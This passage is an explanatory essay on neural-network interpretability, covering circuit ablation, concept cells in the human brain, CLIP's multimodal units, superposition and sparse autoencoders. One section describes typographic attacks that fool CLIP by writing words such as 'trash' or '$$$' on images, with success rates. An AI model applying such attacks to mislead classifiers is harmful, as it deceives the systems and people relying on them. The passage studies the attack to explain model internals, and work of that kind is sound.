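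If these preferences are 4.6, 1 and 5, for example, faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4, or 0.9. They also did the reverse, ablating the group and leaving the rest intact, in which case the preference should disappear. The first test shows whether the group is sufficient for the behaviour, and the second whether it is necessary. About 100 units were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests. (A unit counts separately at each word position, and the attention layers, which move information between words, kept working throughout.)

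Earlier studies had found that circuits made from the learned features of sparse autoencoders were much smaller than circuits made from the network's own parts. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to those studies' use of the feed-forward layer's output, in which the second set of weights has already mixed the units' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and RelP closed the remaining gap with autoencoders trained on the same layers. A small circuit can still be hard to understand if its units lack a simple description.

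In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring units and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. They then scaled a single "say a capital" unit up or down on 50 similar questions, and in most cases could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The hand-picked groups are weak evidence about the other 234 units, but the effect of the single unit is good evidence that the model uses it.

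The agreement sentences follow four fixed patterns, and other tasks give less stable results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. The units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up only about 4% of any one circuit. Removing these shared units still lowered accuracy on their own task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's shared units did. But RelP and a rival scoring method mostly chose different units for the same task, and only 16% of the units chosen by either method were chosen by both. In one model, circuits made from autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent. A group of units can therefore pass a test of necessity without being the one set that performs the task.

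### What ablation can get wrong

Ablating a unit can make it look unimportant because the rest of the network compensates for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer from a language model and found that a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers that had been suppressing the answer also suppressed it less. This happened even though the model had not been trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation, though partial and uneven, after removing single attention heads, the components of an attention layer.

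Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this "backup" is at work before anything is removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units had a large effect. Giving them the activations they would have had for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. (This supplies a contrary signal as well as removing the correct one, so removal alone would presumably do less.)

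They then changed the main units' activations gradually and measured how much 81 later components, including many single units, contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 if the main units favour neither answer, and −1 if they have their activations for the opposite statement. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally it contributes −2, which works against the right answer. With the main units neutral, it contributes +1. The components changed steadily with λ, so although this one looks like a backup that has just switched on, it lacks the abrupt change such a backup would show. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative γ. The lines also predicted contributions at values of λ that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The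 evidence comes almost entirely from one task, so other cases of backup may work differently.

Even setting a unit to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 5. Zero is five times as far from neutral as the usual value for a false statement, so setting the unit to zero signals "false" very strongly. Setting units to their averages can do more harm than setting them to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in an image network. This may be because a ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero. If it outputs 10 for one picture in ten and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, which it never outputs.

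A combination of activations can be unnatural even if each activation is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that always lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and two units have activations (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. Copying the first unit's activation from the first input to the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Suppose also that a ReLU unit in the next layer adds the two activations and has a bias of −1.5. No normal input makes this unit fire, because the sum never exceeds about 1.41 within the circle, but the altered activations make it output 0.5. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal inputs don't. The network's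 behaviour may then seem to confirm a researcher's explanation for the wrong reason.

Testing whether the agreement circuit's 200 units are sufficient means setting nearly all the other units to their averages at once, a combination that no sentence is likely to produce. Testing whether the 200 are necessary changes only those units, which keeps the network much closer to normal use, but other units may compensate for the change.

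## Cells and units for one person

Llama needs about 200 units to match a verb to its subject. A single cell or unit that stands for one person would be the other extreme. Neuroscientists argued about such cells for decades before some found cells in human patients that seemed to fit. Researchers later found similar units in an artificial network.

### Lettvin's joke

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke by Jerome Lettvin, one of the researchers who recorded from the frog's optic nerve. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) retells the story, which Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. A fictional neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in person, in a photograph or as a caricature. He removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is,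 but he can't recall his own. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

Gross defines a grandmother cell as one that responds only to a specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Many such cells may respond to one grandmother, as long as they all respond in the same way, so losing one or two need not matter. The physiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed cells like this in 1967. Gross and others then found cells in monkeys that respond to faces, but even the most selective of these usually respond, more weakly, to several different faces.

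Lettvin's surgeon performs a perfect ablation, which removes one concept and nothing else. Thomas and French found no reported case of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise just one very familiar object, and they take this as evidence that grandmother cells have no causal role. This evidence is weak, because if the cells for one person lie scattered among cells for other things, no stroke or injury would remove only those cells.

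### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded brain cells in eight patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find where the seizures began, and fine wires on these electrodes picked up the spikes of nearby cells. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

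Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made a cell respond. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. Like Lettvin with the frog, they found something that made a cell fire and then varied it.

The recordings contained 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells whose activity could not be separated. A signal counted as responding to a picture if its firing exceeded its average resting level by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes. Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures.

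In a session of 87 pictures, one cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired about five spikes for each of them and was almost silent otherwise. The researchers measured how well a cell separated one person from everything else with a score equal to the chance that a random picture of that person produces a stronger response than a random other picture. The Aniston cell scored 1.00, the maximum. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The researchers counted those among the "other" pictures, but they are misses if the concept is "Jennifer Aniston".

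A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman, so the costume can't explain the response. Fifty-one of the 132 signals responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, and 38 of those responded to a person. Eight signals responded to both a person and that person's written name, but to no other names.

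One group of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House, to its written name and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. If this firing means "Sydney Opera House", the response to the temple is a clear case of misrepresentation, and it matches what the patient believed.

Firing can also depend on what a patient is thinking about. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells, describes an experiment in which patients saw two overlaid pictures and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it. The firing rates of four cells controlled how visible each picture was, and the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. The experiment used only four pictures per patient, so it couldn't show what else those cells respond to. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in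 the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them also fired for other pictures, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's own concept. An "Aniston cell" could therefore fire for a picture of someone else when the patient has to compare that picture with Aniston.

The patients probably don't need these cells to see who is in a picture. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. The researchers suggest that the cells help turn what a person sees into long-term memories.

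### How many cells, and how many people per cell?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the brain has a separate cell for each person. Some of their cells responded to two people, and they could test each cell with only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows. They also thought that finding the Aniston cell at all suggested it responded to other things, because if a cell responded to only one thing, a set of about 90 pictures would be unlikely to include it.

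Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into an estimate. They used an enlarged set of recordings, with 1,425 signals from 34 sessions. An average session had 42 signals and 88 pictures, which makes 3,696 pairs of a signal and a picture. Multiplying this by the chance that a given cell responds to a given picture shows how many matches to expect. For this calculation, suppose that the region has a billion cells and that a person can recognise 20,000 things:

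| Hypothesis | Chance for each pair | Expected matches per session |
|---|---|---|
| One cell for each thing | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000004 |
| Many cells for each thing, but only one thing for each cell | 1 in 20,000 | 0.18 |
| Each cell responds to 0.54% of things | 1 in 185 | 20 |

In the real sessions, an average of 16.4 pictures produced a response in at least one signal. Both versions of the grandmother cell therefore predict far too few matches.

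The figure of 0.54% is Waydo and colleagues' own estimate. They started by treating every possible value of a, the share of things a cell responds to, as equally likely. If a cell then responds to r of S pictures, the probability of each value is proportional to

aʳ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value is 1%. A true grandmother cell would give the same result if its one person happened to be among the pictures, so data from one cell can't show whether it is a grandmother cell. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the signals in each session and concluded that the true value is most likely between 0.2% and 1%.

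An estimate of 0.54% means that about 5 million of the region's billion cells respond to any one thing. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. Lowering the threshold for counting a response from five standard deviations to three raises the estimate to 1.2%, which more than doubles both the number of cells per thing and the number of things per cell.

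The estimate may also be too high. The researchers showed the patients people and places they knew well, which may produce more responses. An electrode also picks up only a few of the 100 or more cells within its range, because most stay silent throughout a session. If the silent cells never respond to anything, far fewer than 5 million cells respond to each person, but the active cells still respond to just as many things. If the silent cells do respond, but only to things the patients weren't shown, some could be much more selective than the active ones, and the recordings can't rule out that a few are true grandmother cells.

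Sharing cells in this way need not cause confusion. If the responses are independent, only about 0.54% of the 5 million cells that respond to Aniston, or some 27,000, also respond to Bill Clinton, so the two patterns remain easy to tell apart. A single cell is much less informative. If it responds to 100 equally common things, only one in 100 of its firings is a response to Aniston. This is hard to reconcile with the part of Barlow's neuron doctrine that says a single cell's activity has its own meaning, as a word does.

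The things a cell responds to are often related, though. The day after the first recording, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the TV series *Friends*. One label might therefore cover several of the cell's responses, but it would have to be broader than "Jennifer Aniston".

### Mixed responses in the mouse cortex

Looking for the picture that excites a cell tends to pick out cells with clear preferences. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, instead analysed a large public set of recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. During the recordings, the mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen and earn a reward (The Transmitter, *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*).

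The researchers compared cells by their patterns of response and checked whether cells within an area fell into distinct groups. Cells in the primary sensory areas, such as the one for vision, did, but elsewhere there were mostly no clear divisions. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, most of the more than 14,000 cells responded to changing combinations of sensation, movement and decision-making. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* quotes one of the researchers as calling specialised cells the exception.

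Mixed responses can make a group of cells more useful. Suppose one cell outputs 1 for anything red, another outputs 1 for any circle, and the animal must respond to red circles and black squares but not to black circles or red squares. No weighted sum of the two cells can do this with a single threshold. Now add a cell that outputs 1 only for red circles. Giving the three cells weights of −1, −1 and 2 produces these sums:

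| Shape | Red cell | Circle cell | Mixed cell | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Black circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Posani and colleagues counted how many ways of dividing the experimental conditions a weighted sum of cells' firing could separate, and found nearly the maximum in every brain area they studied. A downstream cell could therefore read out almost any of these divisions, even though few single cells have an obvious label.

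These results make it risky to assume that the cells in the famous examples are typical. They don't contradict the human recordings, because the mice did only one simple task and the researchers studied the cortex rather than the hippocampus, where many of the human concept cells are.

### CLIP's units for people

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with their captions. One part of CLIP processes pictures and another processes text. The researchers studied units near the end of the picture part, so a unit that responds to a word is responding to a picture of the written word.

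One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the written word "spider", as well as to real spiders. An older image network had a unit that responded to photographs of faces, but not much to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's training encourages this broader range of responses, because a photograph, a cartoon and a poster with someone's name on it may all have captions that mention the same person.

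Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable, found that another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and could make no sense of the remaining 6%. CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it recognises and represents them with combinations of units. It can also often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the researchers could not find a unit for the city.

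### The Donald Trump unit

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version of CLIP. The unit responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. Someone who saw only the examples that activate it most would take it for a simple Trump detector.

To see what the rest of its activations meant, the researchers divided its whole range into equal steps and collected the same number of pictures from each step, about 650 in all. Filling the extreme steps meant checking millions of pictures. Someone then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. The researchers measured activation in standard deviations from zero, and separately tested photographs of particular people:

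| Activation | Typical pictures |
|---|---|
| Above 30 | More than 90% related to Trump |
| Lower, but still positive | Associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon |
| Near zero | The great majority of all pictures |
| About −3 to −6 | Rainbow flags, Martin Luther King Jr. |

The original sample contained only four pictures related to black or gay rights, so the researchers checked the last row with 20 more from a web search. The negative values are the unit's sums before ReLU, which sets them to zero. The unit therefore passes the same output to later layers for a rainbow flag as for any other picture with a negative sum.

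Collecting equal numbers of pictures from each step also hides how rare the strongest activations are. Suppose the unit exceeds 10 standard deviations on 1,000 pictures, and that pictures become ten times rarer with each further 10 standard deviations. The shares of Trump pictures below are invented too, but they show what can happen:

| Activation | Pictures | Share related to Trump | Trump pictures |
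|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| 20 to 30 | 90 | 60% | 54 |
| Above 30 | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

The top ten pictures are almost all of Trump, but with the threshold at 10, only about 24% of the unit's firings would involve him. Recall is also hard to estimate with this method, as Goh and colleagues point out, because any Trump pictures that barely activate the unit would be lost among the huge number of pictures with activations near zero.

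### When strong and middling activations differ

The Trump unit's weaker activations seem closely related to its strongest ones, since Pence was Trump's vice president. The difference is sharper in another unit. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa unit, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", the name of a country in West Africa. They labelled more than 400 pictures for it in the same way. Its strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity.

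This is better evidence than the three sample texts per range that Haider and colleagues showed for a component of Llama, because the person labelling the pictures didn't know how strongly each one activated the unit. A label based on the top-activating examples, such as "African flags and country names", would miss what usually activates the unit.

Goh and colleagues suggest that a person's appearance gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag gives strong evidence but appears much less often. The unit could then represent "Africa" at every activation level, with higher activations meaning greater certainty. This resembles Barlow's interpretation of a fast-firing cell. It would also explain why Pence activates the Trump unit, since a picture of Pence makes a caption about Trump more likely. Whether or not this explanation is right, a middling activation predicts different pictures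 from a strong one, so a useful label has to specify the activation level.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) traced the influence of single units through later attention layers to the output. Each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. A unit that is weakly active on many more pictures than that must usually make little difference to CLIP's answers by itself, although many small effects could add up.

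### Fooling CLIP with a word

Because CLIP's units respond to text, Goh and colleagues could change how it classified an object by writing on the picture. They call this a typographic attack. They put the same word in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often CLIP changed its answer to the class they wanted:

| Text on the picture | Intended answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
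| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Pictures that CLIP had already put in the intended class did not count as successes.

The researchers found three of these attacks, all except "shark", by looking for units that respond to particular text. One unit responds to piggy banks and also to "$$$", so they predicted that dollar signs could make CLIP mistake other things for piggy banks. When they added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

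Whether the unit's response to the dollar signs is an error depends on what its firing means, as with the frog's response to a black disc. If it means "piggy bank", firing at the dollar signs is an error. If it means "something to do with money", the response is correct, and the error arises when later steps use money as evidence of a piggy bank. OpenAI's name for it, the finance unit, fits the second reading better.

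The Halle Berry cell also responded to her written name, but the patients were almost always right when asked whether each picture contained a human face. Other cells must therefore have distinguished faces from names. A unit that responds to both can be useful as long as the rest of the system can tell them apart.

The attacks are good evidence that CLIP confuses words with things, but weaker evidence that any particular unit is responsible, because adding text changes many units at once. In a separate experiment, Goh and colleagues changed units directly. They gave CLIP a blank picture, raised the activation of a unit linked to an emotion, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. For the finance unit, one could instead hold its activation at the value it had before the dollar signs appeared. If CLIP then recognised the dog again, the unit would be necessary for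 the attack.

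## The cat-and-car unit: several meanings or one that was overlooked

CLIP's finance unit responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, which both fit under the word "money". InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, has a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years nobody had a word that covered both, and the unit became the standard example of one with several unrelated meanings. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made it famous announced that it detects V shapes.

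### Cats, cars and dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls the unit 4e:55, after its layer and number. The paper relies mainly on feature visualization, which changes an image little by little to raise a unit's activation, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the unit fire more. For 4e:55, the images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. The paper concludes that the unit responds to each of these separately, and not to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

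Olah and colleagues called 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, polysemantic. A unit can respond to more than one kind of picture and still have one meaning. Another unit in the same network responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, which earlier layers detect along two separate pathways that inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues count this unit as having one meaning because "dog head" covers both cases. Whether a unit is polysemantic therefore depends on whether the cases it responds to are related, and for 4e:55 people had judged that by looking at pictures.

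Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections.

Olah and colleagues also thought they had seen how this mixing arises. One unit in layer 4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. They expected the next layer to have a car unit too, but the 4c unit connected strongly to a number of units that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Because the network had a pure car unit and then mixed it with something else, they took the mixing, which they called superposition, to be useful in itself. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer could still distinguish them, and the network would need one fewer unit.

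### Five features in two dimensions

Whether a network can really store more features than it has units is hard to check in InceptionV1, because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore invented the features and trained small networks to store them. Each input is a list x of feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to restore it:

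h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the shorter list. Wᵀ is the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature out along the direction it used to store it. Each off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two features' directions, which is the amount of one feature that leaks into the output for the other. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible, counting errors more heavily for more important features.

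Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features and only two hidden numbers. When the features were common, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When they were rare, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, so neighbours overlap by 0.31. Corners further apart are at 144 degrees and overlap by −0.81. If feature 1 is present alone with the value 1, the five sums before the bias are

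1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so that interference causes no error. A bias of −0.31 also removes the two small positive sums, but it reduces the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening the directions. If their length is 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, the output for feature 1 is 1 and the other four are zero. Trained networks used both longer directions and a negative bias. A network without the ReLU can't filter out interference this way, and never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

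The trick fails when features appear together. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the outputs are as follows:

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. The overlapping codes for A, B and C from Hinton's time had much the same problem.

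How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. Suppose there are five features that occur independently. If each is present in 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 2% contain more. If each is present in half the inputs, 81% contain more than one. A photograph contains very few of the things it could contain, so it seems reasonable to expect features to be rare in real networks. But Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how much carries over from networks this small to real ones.

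### Packing is not the same as mixing

In superposition, a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Polysemanticity means that a single unit responds to several features. The pentagon has both, since its five directions can't all lie along two axes, and at least one of the two hidden units has to respond to several features.

Units can also mix features when a layer has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. If we rotated the scene network's layer by 45 degrees in the plane of its lamp unit and bed unit, both new units would respond to lamps and to beds. There would still be two features in two dimensions, with their directions at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*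 (2024) points out that it can happen even where an activation function favors aligning features with units.

A layer can also represent more things than it has units without any unit obviously mixing concepts. Six on-or-off units can tell 24 people apart while each unit still has a name such as "English" or "oldest generation", so someone who listed the units' labels would find nothing odd.

Sometimes a unit mixes features because that is the best use of it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with one on-or-off unit and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. The network has to predict the word, and its penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of words among which it is left guessing:

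| The unit fires for | Penalty in A | Penalty in B | Penalty in C and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 | ln 3 | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.69 |

The network does better if its only unit is polysemantic, even if A and B have nothing in common. Bricken and colleagues came to this example after they trained language models in ways that prevented superposition, in some cases by letting only one unit be active at a time, and found that the units were still hard to interpret.

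Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that units can become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough units for all the features. A network starts with random weights, so each feature initially activates some units more than others. Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 units, and each feature starts out strongest on a random unit. The 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs will. Lecomte and colleagues found that training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it, for instance if it penalises activity or if the units are noisy.

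So 4e:55 could respond to cats and cars for any of these reasons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), demonstrating superposition requires feature directions that aren't at right angles and a stated way of recovering the features from the activations. The strong claim also requires more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. A list of what each unit responds to provides none of this evidence.

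Another possibility is that people have missed what the cases share, and the unit isn't mixing anything. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this possibility for language models, and criticizes earlier work on polysemanticity for never checking whether the inputs that activate a unit share a word form. A unit that fires for both river banks and savings banks, for example, may be responding to the word "bank" rather than to two concepts.

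### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that mix many units, researchers have to find those directions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to do this in a small language model with a single layer of 512 feed-forward units. One of these units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The autoencoder takes in the layer's activations, a vector x, and rewrites it as

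x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 that the autoencoder has learned, and fᵢ is the non-negative activation of the corresponding feature. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features account for each vector. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has units. Bricken and colleagues trained versions with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

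They argued that the typical learned feature was interpretable and the typical unit was not. The median unit scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. They also presented several features that had specific effects on the model's output and didn't correspond to any unit. This was strong evidence that, in this model, there are better things to look at than units. It was weaker evidence for superposition, because learned directions would also be more interpretable than units if the features were merely rotated relative to the units.

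Confidence in learned features has since declined. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's account from September 2026, recalls that teams who decomposed the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might fire on anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or on unrelated text. Attempts to use the features for practical tasks such as lie detection mostly did no better than simpler methods. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* also mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it.

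Part of the difficulty is that training can give the autoencoder polysemantic features, even though it is meant to get rid of polysemantic units. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41. It does badly when only one of the concepts is present, because then it restores half of that concept and adds an equal amount of the other. Training therefore favors the merged feature if the concepts appear together often enough.

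*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes the general case. The result depends on how often the concepts occur together, which can be often even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent concepts that are each present 90% of the time occur together 81% of the time.

The equation is also limited because it describes each concept as an amount along a straight line. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, argues that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes in several dimensions, and that a method that looks only for straight lines will tend to break these shapes into pieces.

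### The V shape

Nick Cammarata, who had studied 4e:55 with Olah and now works at Goodfire, took back both findings in October 2026. He reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the car circuit was misread. If the network had stored the car among the dog units, something in a later layer would have to retrieve it, and nothing there reads that combination. The car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah had published, and he knows of no other.

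This objection is good because it concerns what the network uses. The car unit does have strong weights to the dog units, and a classifier trained on the dog units might well detect when a car is present. But as with the sentiment unit, the network itself may not use information that an outside classifier can extract.

Cammarata now reads 4e:55 as responding to a shape that cats and cars share. In passages of the essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes opening the grid of cat and car pictures, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondering what one thing it might be. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. He then found more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose or shape shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe a puzzling unit without using any groups of nouns.

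Three news reports describe how the unit responds to other pictures. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the pictures that make it fire, and reports that rounded shapes push the unit in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* specifies the corner of the pool table and adds the nose of a bullet train.

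Head Topics, which is only a news aggregator, also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. In the revised version, Cammarata says that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. This could mean that any V activates the unit, and cats and cars are just the most common Vs in the photographs. Or it could mean that the unit responds to Vs in general but more strongly to a V with whiskers or headlights. If the second reading is right, Olah and colleagues were partly right, since the eyes, whiskers and shiny metal in their feature visualizations were there because they raised the activation.

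### Would any V do?

We can easily find something that a handful of pictures share. Suppose we have five pictures and can think of 1,000 properties, each of which is true of half of all pictures and has nothing to do with the unit. The chance that all five pictures have a given property is 1 in 32, so about 31 of the properties will fit by luck. Noticing that cats and cars both have a V in them is therefore poor evidence by itself that the unit detects Vs. A better test is to use the label to predict whether the unit will fire on ten new pictures. An irrelevant property of this kind has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of being right every time.

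*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about Cammarata's claims, invents a good example. A unit responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. This explanation can be tested, because the unit should respond to other Italian products but not to a red sports car from Germany.

Any general word can be written out as a list of the things it covers. "V shape" is better than a list only if it tells us which new things belong on it. So the V reading has to predict something that "cat or car" does not:

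| Picture | "Cat or car" predicts | "V shape" predicts | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | Perhaps some firing, since it resembles a cat's | Firing | Fires |
| Nose of a bullet train | Perhaps some firing, since it resembles a car's front | Firing | Fires |
| V-shaped flame | No firing | Firing | Fires |
| Corner of a pool table | No firing | Firing | Fires |
| Dobermann's face | No firing | Probably no firing | Does not fire |
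| Snail's shell | No firing | No firing | Does not fire |
| Round shapes | Nothing in particular | No firing, perhaps inhibition | Inhibited |

The pool table and the flame provide most of the evidence against the cat-and-car label. Neither looks like a cat or a car, so somebody who believed in a cat-and-car unit would not have expected it to fire for either. The snail's shell doesn't help us choose between the labels, because neither covers it. The same is true of the dobermann, and its long, narrow face and often pointed ears would have made it easy to find a V if the unit had fired. "V shape" needs a definition that settles such cases, and the furry cat legs, before anyone looks at the activation.

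A unit that adds up evidence for converging edges and subtracts evidence for curved ones would be inhibited more by a ball than by a bookshelf. Merely responding to cats and cars would not explain this difference. Since InceptionV1 uses ReLU, however, later layers receive zero from the unit in both cases unless there is also a V nearby. The ball's curved edges would then reduce the unit's response to the V.

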